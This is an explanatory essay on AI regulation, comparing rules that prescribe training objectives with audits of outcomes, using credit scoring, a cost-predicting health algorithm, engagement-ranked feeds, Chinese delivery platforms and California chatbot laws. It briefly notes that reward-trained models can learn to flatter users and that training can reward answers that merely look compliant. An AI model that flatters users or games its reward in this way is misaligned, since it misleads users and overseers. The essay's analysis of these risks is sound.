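# Whether Regulators Should Prescribe the Training Objectives of AI Systems or Audit Their Outcomes

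## From training objective to outcome: where a rule can apply

Machine-learning systems help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a course of treatment. They also choose which posts people see, and the newest answer questions on almost any subject. Developers choose a quantity for such a system to maximise or minimise, called the training objective, and a computer program adjusts the system until it scores well, so nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. A good score does not guarantee that the system treats people as the public would want. Governments can require or forbid particular objectives, or they can leave the objective to the developer, measure the system's effects on people, and act on the measurements. Other rules fall between these two approaches.

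Consumer credit is a convenient place to see the options, because lenders have scored applicants by formula for decades and most steps leave records.

### One lender's model, step by step

To predict whether an applicant will repay, a lender looks at how earlier borrowers with similar records turned out. The firm first has to decide what counts as default, which might mean falling 90 days behind within two years, or missing any payment at all. The outcome it picks becomes the target variable, the recorded result that the model learns to predict. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this choice matters with the example of a police department. Some past officers were good at making arrests and others at building rapport with residents, so a hiring model that predicts arrests will skew the department towards people who make arrests.

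The data come next. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that the US non-profit drew up with a group of banks, lists the usual inputs: payment history, the share of available credit already in use, the length and mix of past borrowing, and recent applications. Defaults are scarce in such records, since fewer than 10% of borrowers worldwide fall behind. The lender's own records also cover only the people it approved, so it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid its loan. Researchers call this gap selective labels. Some lenders use a technique known as reject inference to estimate how those applicants would have done.

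The firm then picks a loss function, a formula that turns prediction errors into a penalty, such as log loss, which is common for yes-or-no outcomes. If the model gave a borrower a default probability of p, the penalty is −ln(p) if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) if the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty over past borrowers as small as possible. If 8 of 100 past borrowers with identical model inputs defaulted, predicting 8% for each gives the lowest possible average penalty, 0.279, compared with 0.287 for predicting 5% and 0.334 for predicting 20%. So training pushes the prediction towards the default rate in the data. The formula has no term for profit, for the hardship of a borrower who takes on a loan and defaults, or for the reliable person whom the lender turns away.

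Developers can add terms to the training objective. FinRegLab notes that many machine-learning methods already include one that discourages the model from reacting too strongly to unusual cases. Adding a term for the gap in scores between two groups of applicants would also change what the training program searches for.

Kleinberg and colleagues separate two programs that people tend to lump together. The "trainer" takes data and an objective and produces a model. The "screener" is that model, which takes one applicant's details and returns a prediction. Once people have chosen the target, the data and the candidate inputs, the screener follows more or less mechanically, so a regulator looking for the human decisions should examine the trainer.

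The lender decides who gets a loan by applying a cut-off to the screener's output, and it sets that cut-off outside training. In one of FinRegLab's examples, a lender approves everyone who scores 700 or more on a scale from 300 to 850, refuses everyone below 600, and looks more closely at the rest. This is usually where the lender takes profit into account. To use invented figures, if a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs it $5,000, lending is profitable on average whenever the default probability is below 500/5,500, or about 9%. A more cautious lender might set the cut-off at 6% and refuse many more people with the same model.

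### How objective, behaviour and outcome come apart

The objective is a number computed on past records. The model's behaviour is the set of scores it gives to applicants, and the outcome is the loans, refusals and defaults that follow. Fixing any one of these still allows the others to vary a good deal.

Two teams that minimise the same loss on the same target can still produce different models if they choose different inputs, data or model types. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a Computing Community Consortium workshop report, points out that even two algorithms with identical rates of false positives and false negatives can make their mistakes on very different people. A model can also fit chance patterns in its training records and then do worse on new applicants than its training loss suggested.

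The gap between behaviour and outcome is often greater. Say the lender makes 10,000 loans to people whose predicted default rate averages 4%. In a steady economy, about 400 of them default. If unemployment jumps and the actual default rate rises to 7%, 700 default, although nobody has changed the objective, the model or the cut-off.

Outcomes also depend on staff decisions and on company rules outside the model. In July 2025 Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations. According to the office, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendations on approval and price until 2018, with no written policy on exceptions. The office also says that, until June 2023, a separate "knockout rule" rejected applicants who lacked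 at least a green card, before anyone had assessed whether they could repay. An inspector who examined only the scoring model would have found neither practice. The office also alleged that Earnest built one model, in part or in whole, to replicate its earlier decisions on a different loan product, and such a model can be very accurate while repeating whatever was wrong with those decisions.

Outcomes then affect the data used to train the next model. People the lender refuses this year supply no repayment records for next year's model. For this kind of reason, the CCC report recommends monitoring results as well as predicting them.

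### Why the regulator cannot simply ask the firm

Most of these gaps would be engineering problems if lenders wanted exactly what the public wanted. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, treat regulation as a principal–agent problem, in which the regulator depends on the choices of a firm with different aims. The lender wants profit, while the regulator may also care about who gets credit, borrowers in distress and the stability of the banking system. Financial penalties do not always align these aims. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, economists who study how to tax and approve AI systems, emphasise that such taxes are hard to apply when limited liability caps what a developer can lose, or when developers hold different beliefs from the rest of society.

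The firm also knows more than the regulator because it holds the training data, knows which alternatives it tried and dropped, and can run the model as often as it likes. The regulator may have to work from a simplified description, because the model is too complex to understand fully or because the firm cites privacy and trade secrets. Waiting for results avoids some of these problems, but results depend partly on luck. A regulator who judges the lender only by its loan defaults may punish it for defaults caused by a recession.

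### Four kinds of rule

An objective rule requires or forbids a particular training objective or part of one. One example is "A lender must not train a credit model to predict the past decisions of its own loan officers."

A process requirement lets the developer choose the objective but governs how the developer works. For example, a regulator could require a lender to look for alternatives with smaller gaps between groups, and keep a record of the search, before using a credit model.

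A performance standard sets a measurable level without prescribing how to reach it. For example, a rule could require every group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

An outcome audit independently measures what a system in use does to people. A rule requiring one could read, "Each year an outside auditor must measure and publish the lender's approval, refusal and default rates for each group of applicants."

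Most of this has a counterpart in older regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts or when its output appears. Planning-stage rules are process requirements, such as the US food-safety rules that make meat processors identify hazards, set their own limits and keep records. Output-stage rules are performance standards. Acting-stage rules specify a technology or a step. An objective rule is most similar to these, since it prescribes a component on the assumption that better results will follow.

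An outcome audit fits that scheme less neatly. If the rule sets no pass mark, no result can break it. A lender that approves half as many applicants from one group as from another has complied once the auditor publishes the figure, and any pressure to change has to come from customers, courts, journalists or a later decision by the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer would count such a disclosure duty as an elementary planning-stage rule if its purpose is to make managers attend to their results. If the regulator adds a required level, the same measurement becomes the check on a performance standard. The "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines is close to such a standard, but it treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, not conclusive proof.

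People also confuse outcome audits with pre-release tests, which measure a finished model before the firm puts it to use. Banks routinely test a model on borrowers from a later period than the training data, or alter its inputs to find out when its predictions fail. In these tests, the tester picks the cases, and nobody has yet gained or lost a loan. An audit measures what happened to actual applicants after the lender applied its cut-off, knockout rules and overrides. Even an honest test in 2019 did not measure what happened to a lender's borrowers in the pandemic year that followed. A legislature can attach a performance standard to either kind of measurement, and it should say which.

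### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

Gillis and colleagues divide the life of a model into three stages: before training (*ex ante*), after training but before deployment (*ex interim*), and after deployment (*ex post*). They distinguish rule timing, the stage a rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which somebody checks whether the firm complied. A regulator can check compliance at the stage the rule governs or later, but not earlier, because there is no model to test before training and there are no loans to count before deployment. This leaves six of the nine combinations, filled in here with examples for the lender.

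| What the rule governs | Check before training | Check before deployment | Check after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: no use of race as an input | Regulator reviews the lender's plans and grants a licence | Reviewer inspects the inputs of the finished model | Investigator inspects the inputs once loan decisions show a racial gap |
| Before deployment: the model must pass a stress test | Impossible | Regulator examines the results before the first loan | Regulator repeats the test after a surprising run of defaults |
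| After deployment: the approval gap must stay under a limit | Impossible | Impossible | Auditor computes the gap from actual decisions |

Late checks save money because the regulator only has to examine firms where something has gone wrong. US disparate impact law, which requires a firm to justify a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, has traditionally worked this way. A case begins with a gap in outcomes, and the parties then argue about how the firm made its choices. The drawback is that some people have already been harmed by the time the check happens.

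Rules on training objectives mostly apply at the first stage, outcome audits can apply only at the last, and process requirements can apply at any of the three. Gillis and colleagues think algorithms make the middle stage newly valuable. A loan officer's judgement is seldom written down, so there is often nothing to examine until the officer starts deciding, but a regulator can run a trained model on test cases before it makes its first decision. The argument seems right for bank lending, where the cost of inspection is the main obstacle. It is weaker where development and use overlap, as when a firm tests unfinished versions on small groups of real users.

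An audit also depends on having a fixed model to inspect. Banks train their credit models in batches and leave each one unchanged until the next update. Companies may retrain search engines and online advertising systems so often that, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, they may not keep enough to reconstruct any single version, and the law might have to require them to store each one. The Earnest settlement requires the company to keep, for each application, the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used it, the decision, the price offered and any later default. An outcome audit would be very hard without this process requirement.

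### General-purpose models

Developers train the model behind a chatbot in stages with different objectives, so there is no single objective to regulate. Kolt (2024) describes training on vast quantities of text scraped from the internet and on feedback from human workers. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, usually under the same log loss that the lender used, but with many thousands of possible fragments instead of two outcomes. Developers then typically train it further on examples of good answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's answers and adjusts the model to increase its reward. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. These objectives can conflict. The most likely continuation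 of a web page may be false or abusive, and an answer that pleases a rater may be wrong. A rule prescribing an objective would have to name the stage it governs, and a later stage could undo its effect.

The lender's model also has a single use, with one target variable, one pool of applicants and a cut-off, so an auditor knows what to count. A general-purpose model may write a student's essay, debug a company's code and summarise a loan application within the same minute, and each use has its own outcomes and could harm different people. A pre-release test can cover only a sample of these uses.

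The evidence is also split between firms. Gillis and colleagues treat the developer and the user of a model as one party for simplicity, but note that a lender may buy its scoring model from someone else. That division is normal with general-purpose models. The developer knows the objectives and the training data but has no record of who got a loan, and the lender, which has those records, usually cannot inspect the training. Their timelines also differ, because a bank that adapts a released model to read loan applications begins a new round of training months after the developer deployed it.

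## What counts as prescribing an objective

Two lenders could have models that give every applicant the same score, even though one lender trained its model to predict defaults and the other to copy its loan officers' past decisions. If one lender can break a law while the other complies, that law contains an objective rule. If the law must treat both lenders the same way because their scores are identical, it regulates behaviour, even if its text often uses words such as "goal" and "purpose".

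Rules on inputs, such as a ban on using race, do not prescribe an objective, because the training program can minimise the same quantity with or without a given input. The table shows how a legislature could prescribe objectives for a lender. Its last row is a duty to disclose the objective, which people often mistake for a rule prescribing one. A lender that publishes a bad objective has still complied with that duty.

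| Form | Example | What the engineer changes | What an inspector examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required target | "Credit models must predict whether a borrower falls 90 days behind within a year" | The outcome recorded for each past loan | Whether those outcomes match the payment records |
| Required term or constraint | "The training loss must include a penalty for score gaps between men and women" | The loss function | The code, and the weight on the penalty |
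| Forbidden objective | "A lender must not train a model to maximise late fees" | The target, and any stand-in for it | The code, and internal records of why the firm chose its target |
| Duty to disclose or justify | "A lender must publish what its model predicts and explain why" | Nothing | Whether the published description matches the code |

If the rule lets the lender choose the penalty's weight, the lender can include the penalty in the formula but set the weight so close to zero that the model barely changes.

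### Required targets and terms

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation prescribes a target for some bank models. A bank that uses its own models to calculate how much capital to hold must estimate the probability that a borrower defaults within one year. Article 178 defines default, broadly, as being more than 90 days late on a material debt or, in the bank's judgement, unlikely to pay in full. An engineer whose records use another definition has to relabel the old loans, and a supervisor can recompute the labels from payment histories. The bank still chooses its inputs and its type of model. The rule works partly because the supervisor needs the default probability for its own calculation, whereas regulators seldom need a specific number from a hiring model or a video feed.

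Germany's Road Traffic Act comes closer to requiring a specific term in the objective. Since 2021, section 1e has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must take into account the importance of each, with human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not be designed to weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

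Suppose a regulator requires driving software to put people before property and to count everyone equally, whatever their age or sex. An engineer who writes the software by hand can turn this rule into a formula almost literally. The software could score each possible manoeuvre on expected harm to people, weighting everyone equally, and consider property damage only when two manoeuvres tie. An inspector could check this by reading the code. Other developers train a neural network on recorded driving, and there may then be no such formula to read. The inspector would have to simulate pairs of crashes that differ only in, say, the pedestrian's age. Even a clear difference in the results would be hard to interpret, because a car whose cameras detect children less reliably will hit more of them even if no engineer gave their lives a lower weight.

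The German rule partly passes the two-lenders test. A developer who gave older people a lower weight would break the rule even if the weight never affected a crash. But the rule governs the design of the finished vehicle, so it prescribes a training objective only where the developer uses the same formula in training.

US procurement policy names "truth-seeking" as a required aim, but the requirement is a rule on behaviour. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Nobody can write truth down as a loss function, and an agency can judge only a model's answers. A developer might make those answers more accurate with better data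 or a search tool, without changing the training objective.

The order's other principle, ideological neutrality, comes closer to forbidding an objective. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Two models with the same slant could therefore be treated differently, depending on whether the slant was intentional. To comply, an engineer might delete an instruction that tells human raters to prefer one side of a political argument, or keep the instruction and disclose it. An agency would have trouble telling which the engineer had done. The order allows vendors to show compliance through system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and discourages demands for model weights. The Office of Management and Budget's implementing memo of December 2025 relies on similar material, such as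 model cards and acceptable-use policies, along with a channel for users to report bad answers.

China's rules for recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also set a required aim that is hard to quantify. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) translates Article 6 as requiring providers to "vigorously disseminate positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that suits the party. An engineer could add a bonus to the ranking formula for posts that a classifier labels as positive, but editors could also pin such posts by hand. Article 11 requires providers to show content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows. An inspector can check this on a phone without asking how the system was trained.

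### Forbidden objectives

Article 8 of the same provisions is probably the best-known candidate for a forbidden objective. It bars providers from setting up models that break the law or violate ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption". The wording concerns a model's effects on users rather than whether it was trained for engagement. A model that maximises advertising clicks or viewing time is covered only if it has such effects. The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), uses the verb 诱导 (to induce or lure), which suggests intent but does not make it a condition.

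Suppose a video app ranks clips by predicted viewing time. To comply with Article 8, its engineers might reduce the weight on viewing time, or add a penalty for signs of compulsive use, such as sessions that regularly run past 2 a.m. They might also leave the ranking alone and add a reminder to take a break. The article does not specify which of these is enough, because it does not define addiction or how to measure it. An inspector has to argue from usage data or the firm's internal documents, since the code will not explicitly identify addiction.

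The penalties under Article 31 are light. Unless another law already sets a penalty, authorities first warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. They fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000, only if it refuses or the case is serious. In practice, much depends on enforcement campaigns. *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms* (Li, 2024) reports one in which officials pressed companies to break up "information cocoons" and protect children and the elderly.

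The draft measures on human-like AI services that China's Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 come closer to banning an objective. Under the draft, providers may not make it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence. Because this clause applies to the design goal, a companion app designed to induce dependence could break it before the app had any users, and an app whose users become dependent by accident might not break it.

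The engineer of such an app would have to stop rewarding the model for, say, the chance that a user returns the next day if the firm had chosen that reward to create dependence. The firm may reply that people return to products they like, and the code would be the same in either case. Few companies will write in a planning document that they want the app to replace the user's friends, so an inspector would learn more from the measures the firm used to choose which version to release and the targets on which it paid bonuses.

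California considered a similar ban for companion chatbots and dropped it from the current section of its code. A 2025 draft of an earlier chatbot law, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" or from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which is what makes slot machines compelling. The draft covered the chatbot's conduct, but a developer that trained its model to prolong conversations could hardly have complied. Some AI researchers want governments to go much further and ban the development of highly capable agents that plan over long periods.

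### What Chinese delivery platforms changed

There is unusually good evidence of how engineers responded to one rule that sounds like it prescribes an objective. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes a market in which two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had almost 98% of the business and competed on speed. Their algorithms assigned orders to riders and set the deadlines. Riders faced heavy fines for being late, so they sped and ran red lights.

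This fed back into the estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawful trip takes 40 minutes and half the riders save 8 minutes by breaking traffic laws. The average recorded trip is then 36 minutes, and a platform that uses the average as its deadline makes every lawful rider late. More riders break the law, and the average falls again. The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018, according to a 2020 investigation by the magazine *Renwu*, quoted in translation in Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*.

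In July 2021 seven national bodies in China issued guidance under which food delivery platforms may not use the "strictest algorithm" as a requirement when they assess riders. Platforms should instead find a middle course (算法取中, which Sheehan and Du translate as a "moderate algorithm") and relax their time limits. The guidance governs the deadline, which a platform sets after its model has predicted how long the trip will take. A platform could comply by adding ten minutes to every prediction without retraining anything, so the guidance does not prescribe a training objective. TechNode's *China vows to improve food delivery labor rights* (2021) also notes that such guidelines have no legal force until regulations implement them. Article 20 of the 2022 provisions then created a duty to protect workers' pay and rest and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay and hours, but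 it did not name any quantity.

The companies described their responses in public filings in the government's algorithm registry. Meituan reported that it calculates four estimates of the delivery time and displays the longest, and Ele.me reported that it does not use the minimum time. An inspector with access to the logs could check Meituan's claim order by order, but could not tell from that check whether all four estimates were too short because riders had been speeding when the platform collected its data.

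The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation (2025) reported a later change that addressed that problem in *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复*, a letter to a city legislator. Platforms had replaced the single deadline with a time window and removed orders from the algorithm's samples if riders completed them implausibly fast or while violating traffic rules. In the invented example, removing those orders would bring the estimate back from 36 minutes to 40 with the same loss function. The model still predicts delivery time, but it now learns how long a delivery takes when the rider obeys the law. Changing the data can thus have much the same effect as changing the target, and an inspector who looked only at the formula would miss it. To check the exclusions, the inspector would need to match the deleted orders against location traces and police records.

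Officials have since relied on rules that are easier to check. Another letter, Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026), reports that the main platforms now allow at least 30 minutes when they assess riders on short trips, in line with a trade body's code, which anyone with the order records can verify. The 2021 guidance already contained one rule of this kind, which stops new orders for 20 minutes after a rider has made deliveries continuously for four hours. At national level, *New rules for food delivery sector* (Cheng, 2025) reported that Meituan, JD and Taobao would voluntarily follow a new recommended standard for delivery platforms. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026), the latest central guidelines require platforms to consult unions and worker representatives when they set estimated task times. These guidelines govern how a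 platform sets the times, but the platform still chooses what its models optimise.

### Rules on product features

Two California laws for children regulate products that people often criticise for maximising engagement, but neither prescribes a training objective. The governor signed both on 10 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

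*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) covers companion chatbots and combines risk assessments and independent child safety audits with detailed product rules, most of which apply from July 2027. By default, a chatbot must not carry memories between a child's conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. It must not send push notifications, and it must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An engineer can implement them in the app without retraining the model, and an inspector can check the time limits by opening a child's account and timing a session.

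The law also requires "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using flattery out of proportion to the context. The training objective may well be part of the problem, because a model that learns from users' approval can learn to flatter them. The developer could lower the reward for flattering answers, write new instructions for the model, or filter its replies, and the law does not specify which. An inspector would pose as a child in test conversations and count the failures. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, one fawning reply would not prove a violation, and the inspector would also have to look at what the operator had tried.

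AB 1709 began as a complete ban on social media for young people. Legislators changed it to prohibit platforms from offering addictive design features to users under 16, according to EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation that lobbied for the change. A platform must switch those features off for those users' accounts, and an inspector can check whether it has. The ranking model may still maximise viewing time with the remaining features.

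The summary in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026) describes an earlier California statute that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors. Broadly, the statute defines a feed as addictive if the platform selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device. Despite the term "addictive", this definition depends on the model's inputs. It would cover a personalised feed that a company trained to help teenagers sleep, but not a feed that showed everyone the same clips, even if those were the clips people watched most compulsively.

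### Duties to disclose or review the objective

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to keep a technical file. Under Annex IV, the file must record what the system "is designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. A provider whose hiring model predicts which applicants will accept the lowest salary could satisfy this requirement by stating that accurately, although other parts of the Act, or discrimination law, might still block the model's use.

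China requires disclosure to both the public and the state. Article 16 of the 2022 provisions requires providers to publicise the purposes and main mechanisms of their recommendation services. Under Article 24, providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file a self-assessment with the authorities within ten working days of launch. Most public disclosures are general, but Meituan's claim about its four estimates is unusually specific.

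An inspector may learn little from such documents. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare the kinds of access an auditor might have. They find that details of the training procedure, including the objective, allow basic checks for errors and can help explain bad behaviour after the fact. But the same procedure can produce very different models, so an auditor cannot predict from it how the finished system will behave. Access to these details is also the kind most likely to expose trade secrets. They favour making developers disclose and justify their objectives, and oppose making them choose from an approved list.

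Inferring the objective from the product is no easier. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, a review of government checklists for buying AI, notes that different objectives can produce the same behaviour. A feed that keeps showing someone cooking videos might be maximising viewing time, advertising revenue or the user's satisfaction ratings. An inspector without access to the training code can therefore catch a disclosure that is plainly inconsistent with the product, but cannot confirm that a disclosure is accurate.

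In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose that financial firms treat an AI system's reward function as a policy document, with the same review, approval and version control. A reward function is the formula that scores an automated agent's actions during training. Their most concrete example is a model that blocks suspicious payments. Let c<sub>FN</sub> be the cost of approving a fraudulent payment and c<sub>FP</sub> the cost of declining a legitimate one. The firm should decline a payment whenever the probability of fraud exceeds c<sub>FP</sub> / (c<sub>FP</sub> + c<sub>FN</sub>), by the same arithmetic as the lender's cut-off.

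The result depends heavily on the cost assigned to wrongly declining a customer, which few firms estimate with care. Suppose the average fraud loss is $200, again an invented figure. If the firm prices a wrongly declined customer at $5, it should decline every payment with a fraud probability above about 2.4%. At $50, the threshold rises to 20%. Fraud losses appear in the accounts at once, while the harm to honest customers whose cards fail is diffuse and slow to show up, so firms tend to leave it out. Aldridge and Krawciw want someone outside the team that owns the model to approve the two costs before deployment and at every retraining. The reviewer would also test whether wrongful declines fall more heavily on customers in protected groups. The firm would keep a version history of the costs separate from that of the model, so that nobody could change the policy unnoticed during a routine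 update.

As law, this would combine a process requirement with a duty to justify, since the firm would still choose the costs. It seems sensible for a fraud model, where the policy depends on one ratio. Aldridge and Krawciw's evidence consists of simulations and accounts of past failures, which do not show whether firms that adopt the review choose better ratios. The review is harder to apply to a chatbot whose reward comes from another neural network. The developer can store every version of that network, but a committee cannot read and approve its contents as it would a cost table.

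### Published statements of intended behaviour

Some developers of general-purpose models publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. The best known is OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026. It is a statement of intent in ordinary language, whereas a training objective is a number a computer can calculate. Developers can connect the two by writing example answers that follow such a document, instructing human raters to apply it, or having another model grade answers against it. Each method turns the text into a different reward, and each can reward answers that merely look compliant.

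A regulator could use these documents without prescribing an objective. SB 1119 requires operators that admit children to publish a safety policy describing how their chatbot is designed to prevent harm, which is in effect a compulsory specification for one topic. An inspector can compare such a document with the chatbot's answers, much as a consumer agency tests an advertising claim. If the answers depart from it, the operator may have trained the model on the wrong objective, used the right objective with poor data, or recently changed the model's instructions. The inspector would need the training records to find out which.

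## The case for prescribing objectives

Few laws prescribe a training objective outright, but there is a serious argument that more of them should. It has four premises:

1. Some harms come from the objective itself.
2. A rule that applies before training prevents harm that an audit can only record.
3. A common objective is cheap to check and treats competitors alike.
4. Some systems are too dangerous to test, so the law has to act before anyone builds them.

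Few people need all four arguments to support prescribing objectives. Someone worried about unfair medical software can ignore the dangers of testing, and the cost of inspections may not matter to someone worried about losing control of AI.

### A health-care model that predicted cost

The best evidence that an objective can cause harm comes from American care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how one widely used product worked at a large academic hospital.

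"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" examined data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the software's inputs, objective and scores, as well as records of what later happened to the patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone at or above the 97th percentile of the score for a program of extra care, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

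The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

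This happened because health systems spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, a model that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

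The study's best-known result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which would not have been available to any model in advance, so the figures do not show the effect of changing the target.

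In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the target. They trained three models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third.

| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
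| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost raised the Black share of selected patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. This increase is much smaller than the one in the simulated swap, but it is a better guide to what a rule prescribing objectives could do. The change was worse for controlling spending, because the selected patients accounted for a smaller share of total costs.

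Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from each score band, at the hospital's enrolment rate for that band, would have given 18.3%. Picking the same number of patients, starting with those predicted to have the worst health, would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then replaced the cost target with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

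Within days of the study's publication, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, to stop using it or show that there was no problem, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost" and that the score was only one of many things doctors should consider, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The study did confirm that the model predicted cost well, but the complaint was about using cost at all. The enrolment figures undercut the company's claim that the score was only one of many considerations.

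### Replacing engagement on Twitter

In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what this ranking did to the feeds of 806 American users. For each user they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated these tweets in random order.

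The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but liked the political ones among them less.

Milli and colleagues then tried another objective. For each tweet, they asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and scored the answer 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. They built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

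Almost all of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore show them more of what they already believed. In another variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more content from their own side, but it added a social aim that was not part of the users' ratings.

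This evidence is weaker than the hospital study's. The researchers reordered about 20 tweets per user, roughly half of which Twitter had already chosen for engagement, and nobody used the new feed day to day. Northwestern University (2026) describes a larger, two-month experiment covering about 20 million posts. It compared an engagement feed and a chronological feed with one that ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants enjoyed the platform as much as before. But a company could make such adjustments after its model predicts engagement, without changing the training objective.

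### Whether measurement was enough

An opponent of objective rules can point out that researchers found these faults without such rules, by measuring results. They published their findings, and in the hospital case the manufacturer started work on a new target. A regulator that had prescribed a target in 2015 might well have chosen cost. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to measure accuracy when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar models.

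But an auditor who measured the software against the firm's own target would have missed the problem. The software predicted cost accurately for both races, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say that bias from a badly chosen target is harder to detect than other kinds. To find it, somebody has to question the objective by asking what the model should have been predicting.

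Deciding which target the law should require instead is harder. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) studied 9,266 patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One group of clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Another switched to ranking them by how much care management was likely to reduce that risk. A comatose patient on a ventilator has a high predicted risk but little to gain from a care coordinator, whereas someone who has just started taking insulin may gain a lot.

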